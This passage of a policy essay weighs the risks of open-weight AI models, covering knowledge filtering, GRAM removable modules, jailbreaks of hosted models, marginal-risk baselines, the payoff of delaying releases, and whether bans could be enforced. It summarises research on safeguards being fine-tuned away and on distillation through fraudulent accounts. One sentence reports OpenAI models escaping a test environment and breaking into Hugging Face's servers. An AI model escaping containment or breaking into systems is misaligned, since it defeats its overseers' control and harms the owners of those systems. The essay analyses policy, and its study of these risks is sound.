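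These token counts are far lower than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, while *Deep Ignorance* measured whether a model could answer questions. No study, including these two, has yet measured how much fine-tuning it takes to make a filtered model useful for a real attack.

### Training knowledge into removable parts

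A filtered model lacks the dangerous knowledge, so it can't help a virologist who needs that knowledge to develop a vaccine. To serve both the virologist and the public, a developer would have to train two models, which is very expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one training run. The research company AE Studio developed the method, called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), with Anthropic.

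GRAM adds small groups of extra neurons, called modules, to every layer of the model, with one module for each sensitive subject. Training on general text updates the model's ordinary weights as usual. When the model trains on virology, it can use its general knowledge to predict the text, but the training mostly updates the virology module and often leaves the ordinary weights frozen. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up in the module instead of spreading through the model. After training, the developer can delete the module and publish the rest, while keeping the complete model on its own servers for vetted users.

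The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the model's ability to predict text on that subject almost as completely as if it had never trained on that text, and general performance stayed about the same. Fine-tuning the model on the removed subject restored little of the ability. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 versions.

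GRAM may also handle imperfect labels better than filtering does. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, a filter let the unlabelled virology text through and the whole model learned from it. GRAM still directed much of that knowledge into the right module. This could matter because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that removal worked better in larger models when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. But the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A developer could therefore remove a greater share of a dangerous ability from each new, larger model and still publish models that were increasingly good at it.

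According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions.

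### What researchers have not solved

Filtering seems to work best for factual knowledge from a distinct field of science. It works less well for tendencies such as producing toxic text, which don't depend on specialised facts. Hacking may be the hardest case, because finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. The best evidence for filtering concerns biology, but the strongest evidence of dangerous ability in open-weight models concerns hacking.

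Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems. Several concern whether filtering training data will work for real products. Developers train on text in many languages, and a filter that works in English may miss the same material in another language. A model might also work out dangerous facts from harmless documents. Results so far are mixed, and an attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective.

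There is also no standard way to test whether a safeguard will hold. A method may withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another, and nobody can try every possible attack. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that safeguards applied after pretraining resist fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples, but that outside testers have overcome every such method within several hundred steps.

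Few developers report testing whether their safeguards survive once someone has the weights. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported trying to turn its own model, gpt-oss, to harmful uses before release. The other developers may have done more than they reported. But Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that an ordinary safety test covers only the released version and shows little about altered versions.

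Tracing a model after release is also difficult. Developers can hide a watermark in the weights or in the text a model produces, but common changes such as fine-tuning and quantization can make current output watermarks undetectable. People who run models at home often use quantized versions to fit them on their devices, so they may erase the watermark by accident.

### Closed models get jailbroken too

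Defenders of open-weight models reply that closed models are not secure either. Users regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford, one of whom works at Anthropic, write that jailbreaks that take little effort to find can get past even the filters around hosted models. If an attacker can get the same answer from a closed model, publishing the weights of an equally capable one adds less risk than critics suggest.

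Hosted and local models differ mainly in what happens after a safeguard fails. A host that discovers a jailbreak can block it for every user, close the attacker's account and check the logs for what else the attacker did. The attacker then has to find another jailbreak and avoid detection again. Someone who removes the safeguards from a local model only has to do it once, can share the result, and can keep using it in private for as long as the hardware works.

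How much this difference matters depends on how often hosts notice abuse. An undetected jailbreak of a hosted model can help an attacker as much as a local copy of the same model. Some hosts also make little effort to check what their customers do, and an attacker can rent a server from one of them to run an open-weight model.

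## If capable models are already public, is control too late?

It is too late to control models that people have already downloaded, but not stronger models that developers haven't published yet. Whether it is worth holding those back depends on how much they would add to what attackers already have, whether defenders would use the extra time, and how many attackers would get around the restriction.

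### The "already out of the bag" argument

People who say that the cat is out of the bag seldom set out the whole argument. A full version might run like this:

1. Capable models are already public.
2. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
3. The public models already make possible most of the harm that controls could prevent.
4. Somebody will publish stronger models whatever any government does.
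5. Delaying those models gains nothing.
6. Therefore, controlling weights is pointless.

The first two premises are true. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, the model that built working attacks on Firefox, and nobody can make the people who have copies delete them. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI published over BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so a court has no central site to shut down.

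But these premises apply only to models that already exist. A government that can't recall GLM-5.3 may still be able to restrict its successor, and NTIA concluded that restrictions would work best on models that are not yet widely available. The US Congress is now considering rules for future models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, one still a discussion draft, under which a new regulator would arrange evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones.

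The fourth premise is a plausible forecast. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and a purely American rule would not bind their developers. But even if governments could enforce limits only in some countries, those limits might delay the release of the next strong model. The forecast therefore supports the conclusion only if a delay is worthless, which needs a separate argument.

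### "It will not work" and "it will backfire"

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied arguments that opponents of social reform used over two centuries. He distinguished the futility argument, that a reform will change nothing, from the perversity argument, that it will make the problem worse. The two are hard to combine, because a policy that changes nothing can't also do damage.

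Besides arguing that controls on open-weight models are futile because capable models are already public, critics often argue that controls would backfire. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects in April 2026, warned that a country that bans open models would lose its influence over the technology, and that another country would become the centre of open-model development. He also thought that broad restrictions could leave defenders less prepared for cyberattacks. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from a US think tank, cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones. If a rule stopped only American releases, people might download less secure models instead.

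The two views are consistent if they are about different people. A ban might leave criminals' access unchanged but take a useful tool away from a hospital's security team. This is a backfire argument, and it needs evidence that defenders depend on open-weight models and would have no good substitute. The distinction also affects what a government should do. If a rule would not work, the government can try to enforce it better or choose another measure. But better enforcement of a rule that backfires would only increase the damage, so the government would have to exempt defenders or drop the rule.

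### What GPT-2, GPT-4 and LLaMA show

Lambert makes the best case for ignoring the alarm by pointing to earlier alarms. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but held back the full weights, fearing people would use them to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Warnings about open-weight models returned when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, with more focus on biological weapons. Lambert writes that both waves "came and went". Models that run on a single gaming card have since passed GPT-4 on science questions.

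LLaMA seems to show that restrictions fail. Meta announced the first version in February 2023 and gave the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the release as evidence that limits on who may have the weights are hard to enforce. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download in July 2023.

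The LLaMA leak shows that a developer can't expect to keep a model's weights private after giving them to many outsiders. It is much weaker evidence about developers who don't share their weights at all. In March 2023, the month of the leak, OpenAI released GPT-4 through its own servers without giving users the weights.

The GPT-2 and GPT-4 alarms are better evidence for Lambert's side, because they show that experts can overestimate the danger of a new model. But we can learn little about a much stronger model from one too weak to do serious damage. Lambert says that disinformation had "different bottlenecks", and he treats hacking as a more serious case. He writes that the biological risk from GPT-4 was more hypothetical, while the weakness of the world's computer systems is plain. He accepts that publishing weights may become "morally grey" above some level of hacking ability.

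Lambert also asked whether open-weight models were really staying within 6 to 9 months of closed ones in hacking. The hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 suggest that they are. He wrote that if open models kept up, and models like Mythos turned out to help defenders little, people should study how to monitor and perhaps regulate specific abilities. The first condition now seems to be met, which would support narrow rules on hacking ability, but not the general ban that Lambert opposes.

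Some of the harm people warned about has already happened. Lambert concedes that open-weight image generators crossed a "red line" by letting people make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent. The harm from Llama models is more disputed. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had adapted a Llama model. In Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph*, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, called this use "deeply pedestrian" and thought the coverage profoundly misleading.

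### How marginal risk became the test

If public models already make most of the harm possible, the next release has low marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues made marginal risk central to the debate on open-weight models in February 2024. The group included people from Meta and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open releases, but also critics of the industry and academics from several universities.

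"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for assessing a possible misuse. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and how. The next two steps are to establish how much of this risk exists without open-weight models and what defences society already has. The fourth is to look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. A model that gives facts about a virus, for instance, adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. The last two steps are to consider how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and to state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

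Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though they stressed that this did not make the studies wrong. Because of the gaps, the studies alone could not show that open-weight models had made society less safe, but the gaps did not show that the models were harmless either.

The group also judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because hackers already had other automated tools and the group knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk of sexual deepfakes to be considerable. People had long faked such images with Photoshop, but someone with no expertise could use an open-weight image generator that had been fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Many of these generators ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, so the group thought it was generally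 too late to stop their spread, but that authorities could still crack down on versions built to make sexual deepfakes and on the distribution of the images.

The deepfake case shows that when it is too late to control a general model, it may still be possible to control its harmful versions or what people do with the output. The hacking case shows how quickly a judgment of low marginal risk can go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not change the balance dramatically. Security researchers, not criminals, used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, but a lack of ability in open models is no longer a good reason to call the risk low.

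In July 2024, NTIA set three conditions for counting a risk from open weights as marginal. The risk had to be greater than it would be with a closed model, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. A future release also had to add to the risk from weights already public, a condition that mattered mainly for proposals to restrict weights.

The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It advised the government to monitor the risks and the lag between closed and open models, and to prepare to act. It also warned against using marginal risk as an excuse, since the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

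NTIA acknowledged that this approach has a timing problem. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release. NTIA's scope also fit home devices poorly. The presidential order behind the report covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA treated models under 10 billion as out of scope, though it cautioned that newer small models can match older ones above that size.

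By 2026, marginal risk had become a common way to decide how much care a release needs. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for an open-weight release that exceeds the best closed models. They see little added risk in a release that only repeats cheap and widely available abilities. But they note that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available. They also warn that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users may later remove a model's protections by fine-tuning it. They recommend deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new comparison.

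Developers of closed models use the test too. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that at least six of thirteen published company safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Under its framework, Microsoft, for example, considered what a model added beyond the open-weight models already available. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

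### Small increases add up

The result of a marginal-risk test depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous AI models already available. The second baseline rises with every release, so each new model can look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

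Suppose a regulator allows each release to carry 10% more risk than the one before. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1 to the tenth power), though nobody has broken the rule and no single decision looks reckless. If the regulator had applied the same 10% allowance but measured every release against the starting level of risk, it would have stopped the second release.

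Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that does not notice the water slowly heating up. They also describe a faster version, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others follow to avoid losing business, so the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly marked down OpenAI's framework because its marginal-risk clause made the amount of risk the company would accept depend on other companies. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list differing baselines as an unsolved problem and warn that shifting baselines can hide a rise in absolute risk.

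The 2.6 figure is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that every developer uses the full allowance and that defences don't change. If defenders fix weaknesses between releases, the total risk could rise more slowly or even fall. A regulator would need to measure that total from time to time, which is difficult because catastrophes are rare and data on them is scarce.

Comparing a new model with existing ones also works better for some dangers than for others. An attacker who already has a good hacking model may gain little from a second. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if attackers know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. But accidents increase with the number of users. If two chatbots each give harmful medical advice to one user in a million, the second harms additional people however bad the first one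 is.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the objection with an analogy to a laboratory whose work on dangerous viruses has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Pointing to other careless laboratories would be a poor excuse, because each one is another possible source of a pandemic. The analogy works well for accidents but less well for publishing a second copy of something that attackers already have. Williams and colleagues note that people in biology do sometimes accept that one more laboratory adds little risk when several already work with a virus, but those laboratories operate under strict oversight.

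A fixed baseline can cause problems too. If a stronger model is already free to download, blocking a weaker one may deprive its users of a lot and prevent almost no misuse. The moving baseline is useful for judging what one decision would change, and the fixed one for judging whether the total risk has grown too high.

### Exempting anything no stronger than the best open-weight model

A law could account for marginal risk by exempting every model no stronger than the best open-weight one. Companies would then not need a licence for a model that adds little to what anyone can already download. The rules would also loosen automatically each time someone publishes a stronger open-weight model.

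The United States briefly had a rule like this. In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced export controls on model weights. They covered certain advanced closed models, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The controls did not apply to a model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so the threshold could "float upwards", according to the National Law Review. In May 2025, the department announced that it would repeal the framework (MacKenzie, *Commerce Department announces repeal of Biden-era AI Diffusion Framework*).

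Training operations are a rough measure of danger, since GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than its predecessor even though both use the same base model. An exemption based on tested abilities would be more accurate, but companies could still exploit it by making a dangerous ability public, as a reader of Hyperdimensional described in a comment on a May 2026 post. Suppose a company has a new closed model that is unusually good at hacking and needs a licence to sell access to it. The company could take an old, generally weak model, train it to hack equally well and publish the weights. The new model would then be no better at hacking than the best open-weight one, so the exemption would let the company sell access without waiting for a licence.

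Another gap is that the exemption would cover a laptop-sized model that only equalled the strongest open-weight models, which need a very large desktop or a server. The smaller model would give the same ability to many people who could not run the larger ones, and let them use it unobserved. A better exemption would compare a new model with the best existing one that runs on similar hardware.

An exemption for all open-weight models is broader still. In August 2026, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models would be exempt from the White House's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Marginal risk can't justify such a broad exemption, because the exemption would cover even an open-weight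 model far stronger than anything already public.

### What a delay is worth

Some supporters of open-weight models see value in a delay. Lambert calls it a "total blessing" that open models follow closed ones by 6 to 18 months, because this leaves time to watch what the best systems can do. The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading American developers publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, but only after independent risk evaluations. In return, the developers would get legal protection to cooperate on security. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the interval before an ability becomes widely available.

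A made-up example shows how much a longer interval might help. Suppose a frontier model acquires a dangerous hacking ability, and defenders need 24 months to repair the most important systems. Models that fit on a consumer device acquire the same ability 9 months later, within the 6 to 12 month lag that Epoch AI measured for general abilities. Attackers can then use it at home for 15 months before the defences are ready.

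If a rule delays the home-sized models by 6 months, they arrive after 15 months instead of 9. This shortens the exposed period by 40%, from 15 months to 9. If attackers do the same amount of harm in each exposed month, expected harm also falls by 40%.

Some attackers will evade the rule. They might get an equally capable model from a foreign developer, or run a larger one on a rented server. If half of them do so, and they are as dangerous as the rest, the delay affects only the other half and expected harm falls by 20%. In general:

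share of harm avoided = share of attackers the rule delays × months of delay ÷ exposed months without the rule

This holds as long as the delay is no longer than the exposed period. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Situation | Average exposed months | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 15 | None |
| 6-month delay, nobody evades it | 9 | 40% less |
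| 6-month delay, half of attackers evade it | 12 | 20% less |
| 6-month delay, all attackers evade it | 15 | None |
| 6-month delay, half evade it, and defences take 3 months longer | 15 | None |
| 6-month delay, half evade it, and defences take 6 months longer | 18 | 20% more |

The gain also falls to nothing if defences are ready within the first 9 months, because home models then arrive too late to exploit the weakness. If defenders never caught up, a delay would still prevent 6 months of harm, but that would be a shrinking share of the total over time. Delay helps most when defences are nearly ready. If they took 15 months instead of 24, and nobody evaded the rule, the same 6-month delay would remove the whole exposed period.

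The last two rows of the table show how a delay can go from useless to harmful. It could slow defenders who rely on open-weight models to find flaws in their own software, or who can't send confidential code to an outside company. Organisations might also put off repairs because the threat seems further away. If half of attackers evade the rule, a 6-month delay does more harm than good once it sets defences back by more than 3 months. Giving defenders early access to the closed model could reduce that risk, though Lambert objects to relying on a single private company to judge the security of essential systems.

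The calculation depends most on how long defences will take and how many attackers would evade a rule, and nobody knows either number well. It also leaves out what legitimate users lose while they wait. A delay that cuts expected harm by 20% might be worth it for an ability that could shut down hospitals, but not for one that mostly helps people write spam.

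## Could limits on open-weight models be enforced?

Governments can enforce limits on companies that train, publish, host or sell access to open-weight models, but they can do very little about a copy already on someone's computer. Limits would therefore work best against business use and casual misuse of very large models, and worst against a skilled attacker with a model small enough to run at home.

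### The dispute of July 2026

Enforcement became a pressing question in the United States after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that three independent rankings each placed Kimi K3 among the top three models. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July.

American officials reacted during the eleven days in between. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. The administration had not yet written detailed safety standards for American models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out. The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's closed model Fable on an industrial scale. Within hours, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds*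 (Stout, 2026), Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that American firms often need a licence to supply.

The technology news site The Stack reported that officials were also looking for ways to make Chinese open-weight models much harder to use in the United States. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that discussion in Washington had shifted towards banning models by country of origin and requiring labels that state the origin.

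NVIDIA and the newly formed Little Tech Association led an industry campaign to defend open models. Lawfare counted more than 230 other companies and organisations that joined NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta in backing NVIDIA's letter against broad restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, and in August news outlets reported that the White House would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety review. The United States does not appear to have banned downloading them by early December 2026, though the bills before Congress could lead to a ban.

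Before Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, the company or the Chinese government could have kept them private. The United States could only threaten Moonshot, and the threats did not stop the release.

### Whom a ban would bind

Tony Peng, who reports on AI, argues that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because people share published weights around the world within minutes and bad actors abroad would download them.

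MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, disagrees. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants the government to test them and outlaw those that fail. He argues that people would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that US law can reach these companies. He says that outlawing dangerous models would drive them underground, where ordinary companies and users would not want to go. He also points out that governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images even though some people break those laws.

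MacCarthy's comparison works well for harms that grow with the number of people who have a model. If a ban kept a deepfake generator from nine in ten of the people who would misuse it, it would spare most of the victims. The comparison works less well for an attack that one skilled group could carry out, because that group needs only a single copy and a model, unlike a gun, costs almost nothing to duplicate.

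Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who studies AI at work, distinguishes stopping downloads from stopping business use, which is much easier. A company has contracts, auditors and employees who might report it, and a large fine could cost the company more than it saves by using a cheap model.

Whether Peng's objection matters therefore depends on the government's goal. A ban that only law-abiding users obey would do almost nothing to stop hackers. But it may be enough to protect American AI companies from a rival that copied their work, because law-abiding users are the customers those companies stand to lose. In July 2026, Kratsios and Bessent complained mainly about copying.

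### What a rule can reach at each step

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban could prohibit publishing a model, hosting it, selling access to it, using it at work or having a copy at home, and each rule would bind different people. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

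| Step | Whom a national rule can bind | How people can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, chip sellers and data centres | Train abroad, smuggle chips or distil through false accounts |
| Release | Developers in the country, before they upload | Get a model from a foreign developer |
| Hosting | Download sites with a business in the country | Use foreign sites or file-sharing networks |
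| Cloud | Companies that run models or rent out machines | Rent from a foreign host, or hide what is running |
| Business use | Companies and public bodies | Use a renamed or altered copy; staff use it in secret |
| Private device | The owner, if the police have a reason to look | Keep quiet |

A rule can slow a developer down at the training step. Stout reports that Anthropic caught three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company that runs a model can see payments, new accounts and patterns of questions, so Stout thinks it can stop distillation better than any regulator. But stopping distillation may not hold Chinese developers back for long. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, and Nathan Lambert both doubted that distillation could explain how good K3 was.

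Controls on chips also delay developers. According to Kratsios, Moonshot used export-controlled NVIDIA servers in Thailand. Stout cites a study finding that a 2007 US export rule reduced China's imports of the targeted goods in the short term but also led Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents in the same technologies. Chip controls aimed at the largest training runs do little to restrict small models, and they can't stop someone from fine-tuning a published one.

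Release is the last step at which a government can keep the weights from spreading at all. US law gives the government little help in doing so. Stout notes that US export rules generally don't cover freely published software. Cheung and Wang write that the government has had no legal tool for controlling weights since it rescinded its 2025 framework, and even that framework did not cover published weights. The First Amendment's protection of free speech is another obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include speech protections anyway.

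A developer also can't check each user of a model it has published for everyone. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, argued that export controls would force developers of open models to verify their customers, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. The government can act much faster with a closed model. When the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic switched them off for all customers worldwide.

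Hosting sites can remove a file in minutes, but they first have to recognise it. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone in March 2026, and by August Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* put the number above 200,000. Anyone enforcing a ban by country of origin would have to decide whether all of these were Chinese. They would also have to classify the American Llama models that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its R1 model.

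File size also makes a large difference. At 100 megabits per second, Kimi K3's 1,400 GB would take about 31 hours to download. The 4-bit version of Gemma 4 31B, at 17.5 GB, would take 23 minutes and fit on a cheap memory stick. Peng's "minutes" is therefore about right for models that fit on a gaming card. Someone who wants to run K3 needs a site willing to distribute such large files and a data centre to run the model, which gives regulators two more places to enforce a rule.

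Cloud companies are the best place to enforce limits on models of that size. A government could forbid them to offer a particular model or, as some people in Washington proposed, make them liable for hosting Chinese models. Enforcement is simplest when the company runs the model itself and sells access to it. When it only rents out a machine, it may not know which model the customer has loaded, and finding out would mean inspecting the customer's private work.

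American law also treats services and files differently. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would restrict what American firms could supply to it, but Stout says it would not prevent an American from downloading K3. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block many foreign transactions, but it exempts "informational materials". Courts relied on the exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance of surviving in court, which fits Khawam's point about chokepoints.

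The government could limit business use by barring its agencies and contractors from using a model, or by prohibiting sales of a service, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It might not need a formal rule. The Stack quotes an OpenAI executive who suggested that the government direct every agency to issue "soft law that creates FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt. Cautious companies might then drop Chinese models without a ban that anyone could challenge in court, though a hacker would ignore the guidance.

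Authorities would find a banned model on a private device only by chance or while investigating something else. A law against having the model could deter some people and give prosecutors an extra charge after a crime. But running a model at home leaves no record with any company, and Sokhansanj's objection to monitoring personal computers applies fully here. The earlier steps can reduce how many copies reach private devices, but they can't recall copies already there.

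### Would restrictions make things worse?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) goes further than Peng and argues that restrictions could backfire. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people who lose access to open-weight models to turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules. This would move their activity from places where it can be at least partly audited to places with almost no oversight. He thinks this is likely when a government restricts access "without governed alternatives", such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services.

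Gomes's evidence comes mostly from related cases. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips past export controls. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said they suspected or had evidence that employees used public AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Gomes also points to the spread of programs such as Ollama.

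These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the total harm. The smugglers had to move physical goods, and investigators caught them. The survey counted organisations with at least a suspicion, so it can't show how many employees broke the rules or how many obeyed. For a ban to backfire through evasion, the remaining misuse would have to become harmful enough to outweigh the misuse the ban prevented:

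break-even factor by which harm from the remaining misuse must multiply = 1 ÷ (1 − share of misuse prevented)

A weak ban can increase total harm much more easily than a strong one. If a ban prevented half of all misuse, the remaining misuse would have to become more than twice as harmful for total harm to rise. If it prevented only a fifth, the remaining misuse would have to become just over 25% more harmful.

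Gomes's argument also applies more to clouds than to private devices. A ban makes cloud customers harder to monitor if they move from an American host to an unregulated one abroad, but it doesn't reduce oversight of people who already run models at home, since nobody could see that use before the ban. Home use would add to the loss of oversight only if the ban led cloud customers to buy their own hardware, which is expensive for the strongest models but easy for small ones.

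A better reason to fear that limits would backfire is that they could hamper defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Uren, Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved sending real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, instead of the usual days, without sending sensitive data to another company.

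Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, while under attack because closed models refused to help, but this is only one case. OpenAI and Anthropic could give vetted defenders versions with fewer restrictions, and a ban could exempt security teams. A ban that covered only future models would also have let Hugging Face keep using GLM-5.2. But an attack leaves little time to apply for an exemption, so defenders would need permission in advance.

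Just Security argues that limiting American open releases would push even more of the world towards Chinese models, which it says accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year. It acknowledges that downloads don't translate directly into products or sales. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation, and compares such a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices.

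Poorer countries could lose the most if the countries that produce open-weight models agreed to restrict them. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chips AI needs. A government elsewhere can download a small model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to a local language. Without open weights, it would have to send its data to a foreign company, so the enforcement question that Tridgell and colleagues ask also concerns digital sovereignty.

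### What happened with encryption and with models of real people

The United States tried to stop software from spreading once before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them, as a weapon that needed an export licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. By then, MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not restrict printed books in the same way.

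US export controls on encryption worked better on companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with strong encryption at home and a version with weak 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days using spare computer time. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, after years of pressure from industry and a 1999 appeals court ruling that treated encryption source code as protected speech. The court had withdrawn that ruling to rehear the case, so the ruling never settled the question.

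The encryption controls therefore failed to keep strong encryption from a determined person abroad, and for years they left ordinary customers with a weaker product. They also did lasting damage to defenders. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old, weak export keys.

AI differs from encryption in several ways. Encryption mainly protects its users, while a capable AI model can also help them attack other people. A programmer could write a good encryption program alone, but only a few companies can train a leading AI model, so governments have fewer developers to watch. Nobody could print a modern model as a book, since the weights of even one small enough to run at home would fill millions of pages. These differences make release easier to control than it was for encryption, but they matter little once a small model is public.

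Image generators are a more recent test of what happens when a hosting site removes models. Many users fine-tune them to depict a particular person, often a woman who has not agreed to it. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 such models available for download, mostly on Civitai. A home user could make one from as few as 20 pictures, in as little as 15 minutes, on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

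In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai banned AI models made to depict real people. Users organised to save the files, and 404 Media reported that by July they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, often under names that hid whom they depicted. If that count is roughly comparable with the count of such models on Civitai before the ban, about one in seven had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. Others surely survived on private computers and smaller sites.

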